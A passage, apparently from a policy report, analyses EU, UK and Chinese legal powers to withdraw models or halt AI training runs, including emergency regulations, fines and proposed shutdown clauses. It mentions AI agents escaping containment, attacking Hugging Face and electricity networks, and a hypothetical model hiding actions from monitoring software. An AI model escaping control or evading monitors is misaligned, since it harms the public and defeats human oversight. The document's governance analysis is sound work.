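Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request to withdraw a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer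 to withdraw a model without testing it, although a court would probably want good evidence for such a drastic step.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it uses any of these powers. If, during the talks, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic got its models back in June through a similar bargain with the Commerce Department, but did so in private and without a formal decision.

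Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores an Article 93 "request" up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Union's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Nobody risks prison, whereas Anthropic's executives did under American export law.

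This procedure is too slow for an emergency, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The regulation sets no end date for these measures.

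The Commission's power to ban a model overnight through an interim measure may not survive a legal challenge. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that such a ban is much more than a procedure. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the things the Commission can punish, so officials might have to make a request under Article 93 at the same time.

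### What the Commission has used so far

The European Commission could use the powers in the AI Act itself from 2 August 2026. The implementing regulation, which includes the power to order interim measures, took effect on 10 August. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical talks as officials' "first tool of choice" and says they would use formal powers where talks fell short.

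The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

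When a journalist asked on 11 September what the Commission could do about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission has so far only asked questions. It had already received voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

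The scientific panel, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether it affected the Union, and explain what they had changed. That account does not mention a qualified alert.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Lisbon that these questions went out on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That was nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. She said the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

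The European Commission may open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings could lead to a fine but would not take any model offline.

The pace is slow partly because the AI Office has only about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Other governments can also interrupt the Office's access to models. After the American export order, it needed months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing. An unnamed EU official told AFP, which wrote the article, that the Union might hesitate to use its full powers on American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

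### Can the Act reach a training run?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) points out that, according to Recital 97, an explanatory note in the Act, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before then.

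The Commission's 2025 guidelines seem to suggest otherwise. In them, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as starting with its main pre-training run, the long early stage in which it learns to predict text, and expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear of a run before it finishes.

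The guidelines and the exclusion are consistent if a developer's duties depend on what it eventually does with the model. If it sells the finished model in Europe, it must be able to show that it managed the risks from the start of training, and the Commission can punish it for any gaps. During training, though, the developer has not yet placed the model on the market, so officials have very little to enforce. If it never sells the model, the duties might never apply, because the Act's definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, covers someone who develops a general-purpose model "and places it on the market".

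OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, was never for sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out and affected the Union's market. Regnier told AFP the same. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the rules do not cover research, testing or development.

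The officials' reading does not fit the text well. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of "making available on the market", which is supplying a model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and an agent that breaks into a server is not supplying anything. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was on sale. If OpenAI offered it in Europe, the company already had a duty to assess its risks, and testing it in an insecure sandbox could count as a failure to do so. Bloomberg's sources also describe the case as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

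Even where the Act applies, Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run. The closest power it gives the Commission is to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, and only after a test. The Commission might use this power to ask for a pause in further training of a model already on sale, because the guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the model's life cycle. It would be much harder to use against a new run that starts from random weights. Officials could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, but that would not deter a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

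### Internal deployment

Under the Act, a company can become the provider of an AI system, meaning a model plus the software that makes it usable, by putting it "into service", which includes the company's own use inside the Union. For a model alone, the definition of a provider includes only placing it on the market. So a developer whose engineers use an unreleased research agent in Paris might have duties for that system, though probably light ones, but it would have none if they used the agent in San Francisco instead.

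Recital 97 is less clear. It says that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could argue that a model that helps to build next year's product is essential to providing that product. The developer would reply that its current customers would get the same service without the model. No court has decided the question, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

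### What changed in 2026

The Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's current text marks the amendments, and none appears in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. The package mostly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Before the Union adopted the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

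The package aimed to centralise enforcement. According to Mondaq, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. If its officials have a complaint about such a product, they can therefore treat it as a system as well as a model, without waiting for 27 national regulators to agree. The research exclusion would still protect an unreleased model that was not in use in Europe.

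### Emergency powers outside the AI Act

If the AI Act did not cover a dangerous project, the Union's governments could pass a new law quickly under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the Union's two main treaties. The article lets them adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council, where national ministers sit, approves them by a weighted majority, without a vote in the European Parliament.

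The governments used Article 122 when Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022. On 20 July the Commission proposed that every country reduce its gas consumption by 15% over the winter. The Council adopted the regulation on 5 August, 16 days later, although Hungary and Poland voted against it. The cuts were voluntary at first, but the Council could make them compulsory if supplies got worse.

An AI system that had shut down European banks or power stations would clearly affect the economic situation, and the Council could probably use Article 122 to order companies to stop hosting or selling it. The legal case would be much weaker for a training run in Texas that was only progressing very fast. The Council has mostly used the article to deal with shortages and financial trouble, and using it to ban a product that nobody had yet sold would stretch its scope.

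The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is meant to keep goods and services moving in a crisis, so it is less relevant here than its name suggests. The Union wrote it after the COVID-19 pandemic, when countries closed their borders and held on to masks. Once the Council declares an emergency, the Commission can ask companies for information about their supplies and ask them to put urgent orders first. This is a milder version of the priorities power in the American Defense Production Act.

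Member states also have their own powers. The Union's treaties leave national security to them, and the AI Act doesn't affect that. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November. The episode shows that a European government can take partial control of a technology company very quickly, but the Dutch law concerns goods, so it fits chips better than model weights.

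A regulator has acted even faster against an AI product under ordinary privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The order did not affect OpenAI's training in the United States.

### A developer that refuses

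Suppose a Californian developer sells a model to European companies and runs one data centre, in the Netherlands. The AI Office tests the model and finds that it hides some of its actions from monitoring software. The Commission asks the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The developer refuses, saying the behaviour is rare and harmless.

The Commission could order an interim ban the same day if it had prima facie evidence that the developer had broken the Act. The developer would sue in the Union's courts in Luxembourg, but the ban would stay in force unless a judge suspended it at the developer's request.

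The Commission could also start work on a fine. Suppose the developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. If the developer had grown as fast as OpenAI and was now earning $70 billion a year, the fine would equal about three days' revenue. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which would build up until the developer complied, but sets no rate for them. The Commission might therefore have to open new proceedings and fine the developer again.

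The Commission could at least collect the money, because national courts in the Union enforce its fines. Bailiffs could try to seize the Dutch data centre, local bank accounts and money that European customers owed the company. Collecting from a company with no assets in Europe would be much harder.

The AI Act does not let the Commission enter the data centre and switch off the model. The Dutch government might be able to do so under national law, but the developer could then serve European customers from its American computers, with slightly slower responses. Stopping that would mean ordering network companies to block the service, perhaps through an Article 122 TFEU regulation a few weeks later.

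Commercial pressure would probably work sooner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn far more in Europe than they would from reselling one model, so they would probably drop the model as soon as the Commission ordered a ban. European banks and hospitals would not want to depend on a banned model. Most developers would then comply, unless the US government told them not to.

The developer could also comply fully by leaving the European market. Its Dutch machines would then have no customers to serve, and it could use them to train its next model. The Commission would have no obvious power to stop that training run until the developer offered the new model for sale in Europe.

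## The United Kingdom's emergency powers

Britain left the European Union in 2020, so the EU's AI Office has no authority there, and Parliament has not passed an AI law. But Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers bring emergency regulations into force before Parliament has voted on them. Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* explains that Part 1 covers how local bodies prepare for disasters.

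### What counts as an emergency

Under Part 2, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves or risks death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to money, food, water, energy, fuel, communications, transport or health services. The emergency can happen abroad, as long as it threatens damage in the United Kingdom.

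Section 21 of the Act adds three conditions. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. New rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can duplicate an existing law if relying on it would risk serious delay, or if it might not be effective enough.

The King normally makes emergency regulations at a meeting of the Privy Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging a meeting would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any secretary of state can make them alone.

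### What ministers can order

Emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could. The 2004 Act mentions requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation, and banning travel, gatherings or "other specified activities". Ministers can also override existing laws and create new offences.

A British minister could name the model in emergency regulations, forbid anyone to train or run it, and order its developer to surrender the checkpoints, whether or not the law normally treats weights as property. An American president who wanted to halt a training run would have to bring it under statutory terms such as "technology" or "materials".

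The limits on emergency regulations are mostly about proportion and time. The minister must be satisfied that the regulations are appropriate, in due proportion to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. They cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription, or change the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months, far less than under American export law, though officials could also seize machines.

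The regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return early. Judges can strike the regulations down for breaching human rights, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

### A power nobody has used

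Governments declared 12 states of emergency under a 1920 law, mostly because of strikes. No government appears to have used Part 2 of the 2004 Act. Ministers considered using it in 2019, while planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and again at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

In March 2020 ministers imposed the Covid-19 lockdown under a public health Act of 1984 instead of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The 1984 Act let them wait much longer for Parliament's approval. Parliament also passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the virus early enough that it might not qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. Critics, including the former Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption, thought ministers had avoided that Act because it would have given Parliament more control.

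Rees-Mogg's argument could make it harder for a government to use the Act against an AI project. Developers have warned for years that they could lose control of their systems, so a developer could argue that ministers had time to pass an ordinary law and that the need was therefore not urgent. The argument would probably fail if a model had just started attacking hospitals, but it would be stronger if the government was worried only about how fast a company was progressing.

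### A London laboratory with a model trained abroad

Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. An AI emergency in Britain would therefore probably involve a foreign parent company and computers abroad.

Suppose a London laboratory trains its model on its American parent's cluster in Iowa, and its researchers run a finished copy on rented machines near Slough. At 6 p.m. the laboratory's staff tell the government that AI agents on the Slough machines have broken into an electricity company's network. This threatens the energy supply, so it qualifies as an emergency, and a secretary of state could sign regulations that night. The Act sets no minimum delay, so the timing would depend mainly on how long it took to draft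 rules precise enough for a night-shift engineer to follow. That might take a few hours if officials had a draft ready, and a day or more if they did not.

| Recipient | What ministers could order | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory and its staff in Britain | End every job they control, stop using the model and hand over local copies | The parent may be able to lock them out or restart the run |
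| The data centre in Slough | Isolate the machines, then switch them off | Other customers may lose service |
| British network companies | Block traffic to and from the model | Traffic may take another route |
| The parent's cluster in Iowa | Nothing that British officials could enforce on site | Ministers would need help from Washington |

Ministers might not need the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to deal with the network companies. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets them direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network or service to protect public safety or national security. But this would not stop a computer that kept running offline.

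The regulations could end the attack from Slough before morning, but the run in Iowa would continue unless the London staff had the authority to stop it and their parent company let them.

If there had been no attack, and staff had reported only that the Iowa model was improving very quickly, the minister would have had to believe that serious damage was "about to occur" to use the powers. METR's evidence about Anthropic would not have met that test, because it measured the speed of research and did not predict any particular harm.

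### A law about who controls a company

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, block or undo deals that threaten national security. It applies when someone gains control of a company, for example by passing 25%, 50% or 75% of its shares, or gains the right to use or direct an asset. Assets include ideas, information and techniques, so the Act could cover a licence to use a model's weights. Buyers must notify the government and get approval before completing some deals in sensitive sectors, including AI. Without approval, these deals have no legal effect.

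Ministers can freeze a deal quickly with an interim order, and their final orders can force a company to sell what it has already bought. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, the chipmaker that the Dutch government later took partial control of, to sell at least 86% of a factory in Newport, Wales, more than a year after it had bought the stake. Breaking an order can bring up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

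The National Security and Investment Act 2021 would be useful if a foreign state tried to buy a London AI laboratory. But ministers can use it only if the danger comes from a change of control, and a laboratory that improves its own model with its own staff has not changed hands. Ministers could not reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the Act covers only deals completed since November 2020. They could perhaps argue that a laboratory renting a new cluster gains the right to use an asset, and that this counts as a change of control. A court might well find it strange to call that a takeover, since the laboratory already controls the project.

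### The cyber bill and the proposed shutdown clause

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks and extend them to data centres, which Ofcom would regulate. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill would cover standalone data centres whose computers draw at least 1 megawatt and companies' private data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, even if the operator is based abroad.

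A private site just below 10 megawatts could hold about 7,000 H100 chips. Using the same assumptions as for the Sanders bill, these could perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, in about six weeks:

7,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 2.8 × 10^18 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (2.8 × 10^18) = about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

The largest training runs need far more than that, so their sites would be covered.

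Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give regulated companies binding directions for national security. A minister might use this power to make a data centre disconnect a customer whose AI agents were attacking British networks. Using it to stop an AI run that threatened nobody's network would be hard to justify, because the bill is meant to keep essential computer systems secure. Ministers would not always have to publish their directions. In February 2026 a minister assured MPs that Parliament would be able to scrutinise even secret ones, but TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that he later wrote that ministers would lay copies before Parliament by default, with exceptions for national security.

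In UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents proposed an explicit shutdown power. The Commons finished its work on the bill in June without adding this power, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords in August.

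An amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would allow regulations giving the secretary of state power to "direct the shutdown" of data centres, or of AI systems in wide use. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer system, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

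Companies would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and fix it before restarting. These duties address the confusion that OpenAI's staff ran into in September. H.R. 9917 in the United States does not require drills.

Clement-Jones also fixed a gap in Sobel's version by adding any system "operating from data centres". Sobel's version counted an emergency only if the AI system was available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have covered a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Both versions require that something has already failed, so neither would cover a model that was only improving too fast.

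The revised clause has other weaknesses. Neglecting the preparations would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but the clause does not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order itself. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but the order would not lapse if Parliament disapproved. Clement-Jones also added a subsection on penalties without updating later cross-references, so the passage on appeals to the High Court points to the wrong place, a mistake peers could easily have corrected.

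The government rejected the idea, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq. That objection has some force, because Britons mostly use models that run on American companies' systems, and closing a British data centre might only hurt its other customers while the model kept running elsewhere. But it is not a reason to deny ministers the power in cases where it would work. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology as well. Britain had no say when Washington withdrew foreigners' access to Fable 5. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, reminded MPs of the withdrawal in June, just after it happened, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

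### What the government added instead

Early in 2026, a minister described the bill as "technology-agnostic" and urged MPs not to single out AI (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). By September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October, they proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and consultation would follow.

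Commentators disagree about how much this amendment does. Smith calls it a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. She fears that more regulation will delay British access to American models. In *Cyber security*, Miller, who runs the technology side of an AI security company, finds the amendment too weak. He describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and argues that nobody can lose oversight they never had. The minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the power would cover. It is hard to tell who is right until ministers write the detailed regulations, but neither describes a power to stop a model.

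MPs debated the bill again in November, after the Lords had added the AI clause. Considering the other House's changes is normally the last stage before a bill becomes law, so the bill was close to completion at the start of December, but it did not include the shutdown clause.

### The AI Security Institute and the missing frontier bill

The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute tested Anthropic's Fable before launch only because the company agreed. It has no statutory right to see a model, question its developer, delay a release or stop a training run.

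The institute can warn ministers, who would then need to use one of the powers above to intervene. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed amendments to the cyber bill on giving the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government has so far given the institute money instead. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget included an extra £120 million for the institute and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit may find out about an escaped model sooner, but it would still need the developer's consent or a minister's order to switch the model off.

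Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not list one. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A bill covering the most powerful models could give the institute a right to inspect training runs and let officials stop one before it caused an emergency.

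## China's legal and informal means of stopping a company

China's government could probably stop a company faster than Britain's, and often without invoking a law. China has no single AI law. Officials rely on a general emergency law, several laws on networks and data, and rules for particular kinds of AI service. They also have much informal influence, because the Communist Party supervises the regulators, the courts and the managers of state-owned companies.

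### The Emergency Response Law

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's revised *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) took effect on 1 November 2024. Article 2 defines an emergency as a sudden natural disaster, accident, public health event or "social security incident" that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. In Chinese law, a social security incident means something like a riot or a terrorist attack. The Chinese text mentions AI only once, in Article 56, as a tool for dealing with emergencies.

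If an AI agent shut down a city's power supply, officials could probably classify the outage as either an accident or a social security incident, and their powers would depend partly on that choice.

| Article | What officials can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Register sources of danger and order their owners to take precautions | At any time |
| 67 | Close sites that an emergency might hit | After a high-level warning |
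| 73 | Ban the use of equipment, close sites and suspend business that could make the harm worse | After a disaster, accident or public health event |
| 74 | Control buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in a particular area | After a social security incident |
| 75 | Take necessary "control" measures | When an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy |
| 12 and 76 | Requisition equipment and sites, with fair compensation | When an emergency requires it |

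Articles 73 and 74 are well suited to halting a training run, since officials could close the data centre or cut its electricity. Either measure would also stop any internal use of models on the same machines. But both articles apply only after an event has happened. If a laboratory was improving its models alarmingly quickly but had harmed nobody, Article 33 might be the best fit. Officials would have to treat the laboratory as a source of danger that could easily cause an accident, and argue that pausing a run was a precaution.

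Article 17 requires the government of the county where an emergency happens to act first. The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious emergencies. Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate, and Article 25 requires governments to file their orders with the standing committee of the local people's congress and report to it afterwards. Unlike British emergency regulations, the orders do not lapse if the legislature fails to approve them. Article 86 requires the government to end its emergency measures once it has the danger under control, but the government decides when that has happened.

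Under Article 96, officials can fine a company that fails to prevent a serious emergency at most 1 million yuan (about $140,000), but they can also close the business and revoke its permits.

### Powers over networks and data

China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials, with the State Council's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order during a major social security incident. Recent amendments renumbered this provision from Article 58 to Article 60. The government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009, years before the law existed. Such a shutdown would disconnect an AI company's customers and agents in the area, along with everyone else there.

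Other parts of the law are easier to use against a single company. Article 58 now lets provincial or national officials summon a company's head for a talk when they find a significant security risk. The law also lets them suspend a company's business, close its website or revoke its permits for various violations. The law firm Haynes Boone advises companies to include possible "service disruption orders" in their emergency plans.

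The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. They raise fines and add Article 20, which affirms state support for developing AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They also widen the law's reach abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer says Article 77 lets officials freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities seriously damage China's cybersecurity. That could apply to an American company with assets in China if its AI agents broke into a Chinese network.

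Under Article 24 of the Data Security Law of 2021, the state can review any data processing that might affect national security. Training is a form of data processing, so officials could plausibly open a review of a training run. The company could not appeal the decision.

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies, let officials suspend a service if the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious (Article 21). A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17). It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors (Article 19).

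However, Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model to build its successor without registering it, a gap much like the one in the European Union's AI Act.

### Official plans for losing control

China's national emergency plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council reissued in February 2025, mentions AI safety only in general terms and gives no procedure for halting a model.

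A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The second version discusses loss of control directly and recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems. It also recommends emergency controls, including circuit breakers that would halt a system in extreme situations. But the framework is guidance, so it doesn't require companies to build these controls or give the government power to order a company to use them.

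### Ant Group, November 2020

Ant Group, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any previous stock market listing. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech criticising financial regulators.

On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they issued jointly with banks. Ant was keeping only about 2% of its loans on its own books. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, saying the meeting and the changing rules might mean Ant no longer met the listing requirements. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing.

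The regulators had reason for concern, since Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the risk. But that had been true for years, and the exchange had already approved the listing, so the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

Officials let Ant keep operating Alipay while it restructured under their supervision for more than two years. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, or nearly $1 billion, and indicated that the restructuring was largely over.

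### Didi, July 2021

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later, the CAC's cybersecurity review office opened an investigation, citing the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. It stopped Didi from registering new users during the review. On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, saying that the company had illegally collected personal information. On 9 July it ordered them to remove 25 more of Didi's apps.

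People who already had the app could still book rides, so Didi kept operating but could hardly grow. On 16 July officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, arrived at its offices. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined two executives 1 million yuan each. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, about 18 months after the review began.

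The CAC ordered the app stores, not Didi, to remove Didi's app. A Chinese regulator could similarly order cloud companies to stop renting machines to an AI laboratory. The state owns the main power grid companies and the three largest telecoms carriers, which also run many data centres.

Both cases show that officials can block a company's access to money or new customers within days, but not that they can stop its internal work. Didi's engineers could keep developing their software throughout the 18 months.

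### Humanlike agents in 2026

Chinese companies sometimes remove products before officials order them to. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, partly because it worried about addiction and self-harm. Shortly before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the humanlike agents that users could customise.

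This took the government little time or effort, but the rules covered public products that the companies could easily do without. Giving up the model that their own researchers relied on would harm them much more.

### Could Beijing easily stop a leading laboratory?

One view is that the Chinese government could stop a company without a formal order, because managers who depend on officials have little reason to insist on one. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that large private companies in China resemble state-owned ones in their closeness to officials, their subsidies and their role in carrying out government policy. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board.

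Courts are also unlikely to stop regulators. Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argues in *High Wire* that Chinese regulators may leave an industry alone for years, then rush to act once the top leadership signals that it wants a crackdown. Few institutions can restrain them. The CAC is also a Party office, which NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists as one of the law's principal drafters. Companies can sue government agencies, but neither Ant nor Didi challenged its regulators in court.

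Chinese officials may not want to stop a successful AI project. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zhang argues that China's AI rules look strict but that regulators enforce them leniently, because the state wants the industry to grow and also invests in it, supplies it and buys from it. In 2025, for example, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers.

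Local officials may have the strongest reasons to leave a laboratory alone. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu 2011) describes a system in which the central government controls appointments while local governments run most of the economy and compete for growth. A mayor whose city had invested in a laboratory would be slow to report it as a danger. But the Emergency Response Law makes local governments responsible for finding such dangers and responding first.

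Competition with the United States also makes China less likely to stop a company. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They have since become more interested in cooperation, but pausing a leading Chinese laboratory while American ones kept working would be a large concession.

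In the Ant and Didi cases, China's leadership was willing to hurt two of the country's most valuable companies, but neither was central to its plans for competing with the United States, so the cases don't settle whether it would stop a leading AI project. If Xi decided that an AI project threatened the Party's control, officials would probably stop it within a day or two. It is much less clear that warnings would reach him in time, or that he would give up a lead over American companies because of a forecast.

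Foreigners would also struggle to confirm that China had stopped a project. The 2024 revision of the Emergency Response Law tightened government guidance of news coverage during emergencies (Reuters, *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control*, 2024). The law also punishes officials who hide or delay reports to their superiors (Articles 61 and 95). But Yang (2024), a political scientist, describes in *Wuhan* how officials restricted information about the first COVID-19 cases, which delayed the response. An AI accident would be easier to hide than an epidemic because no patients would turn up at hospitals.

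### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

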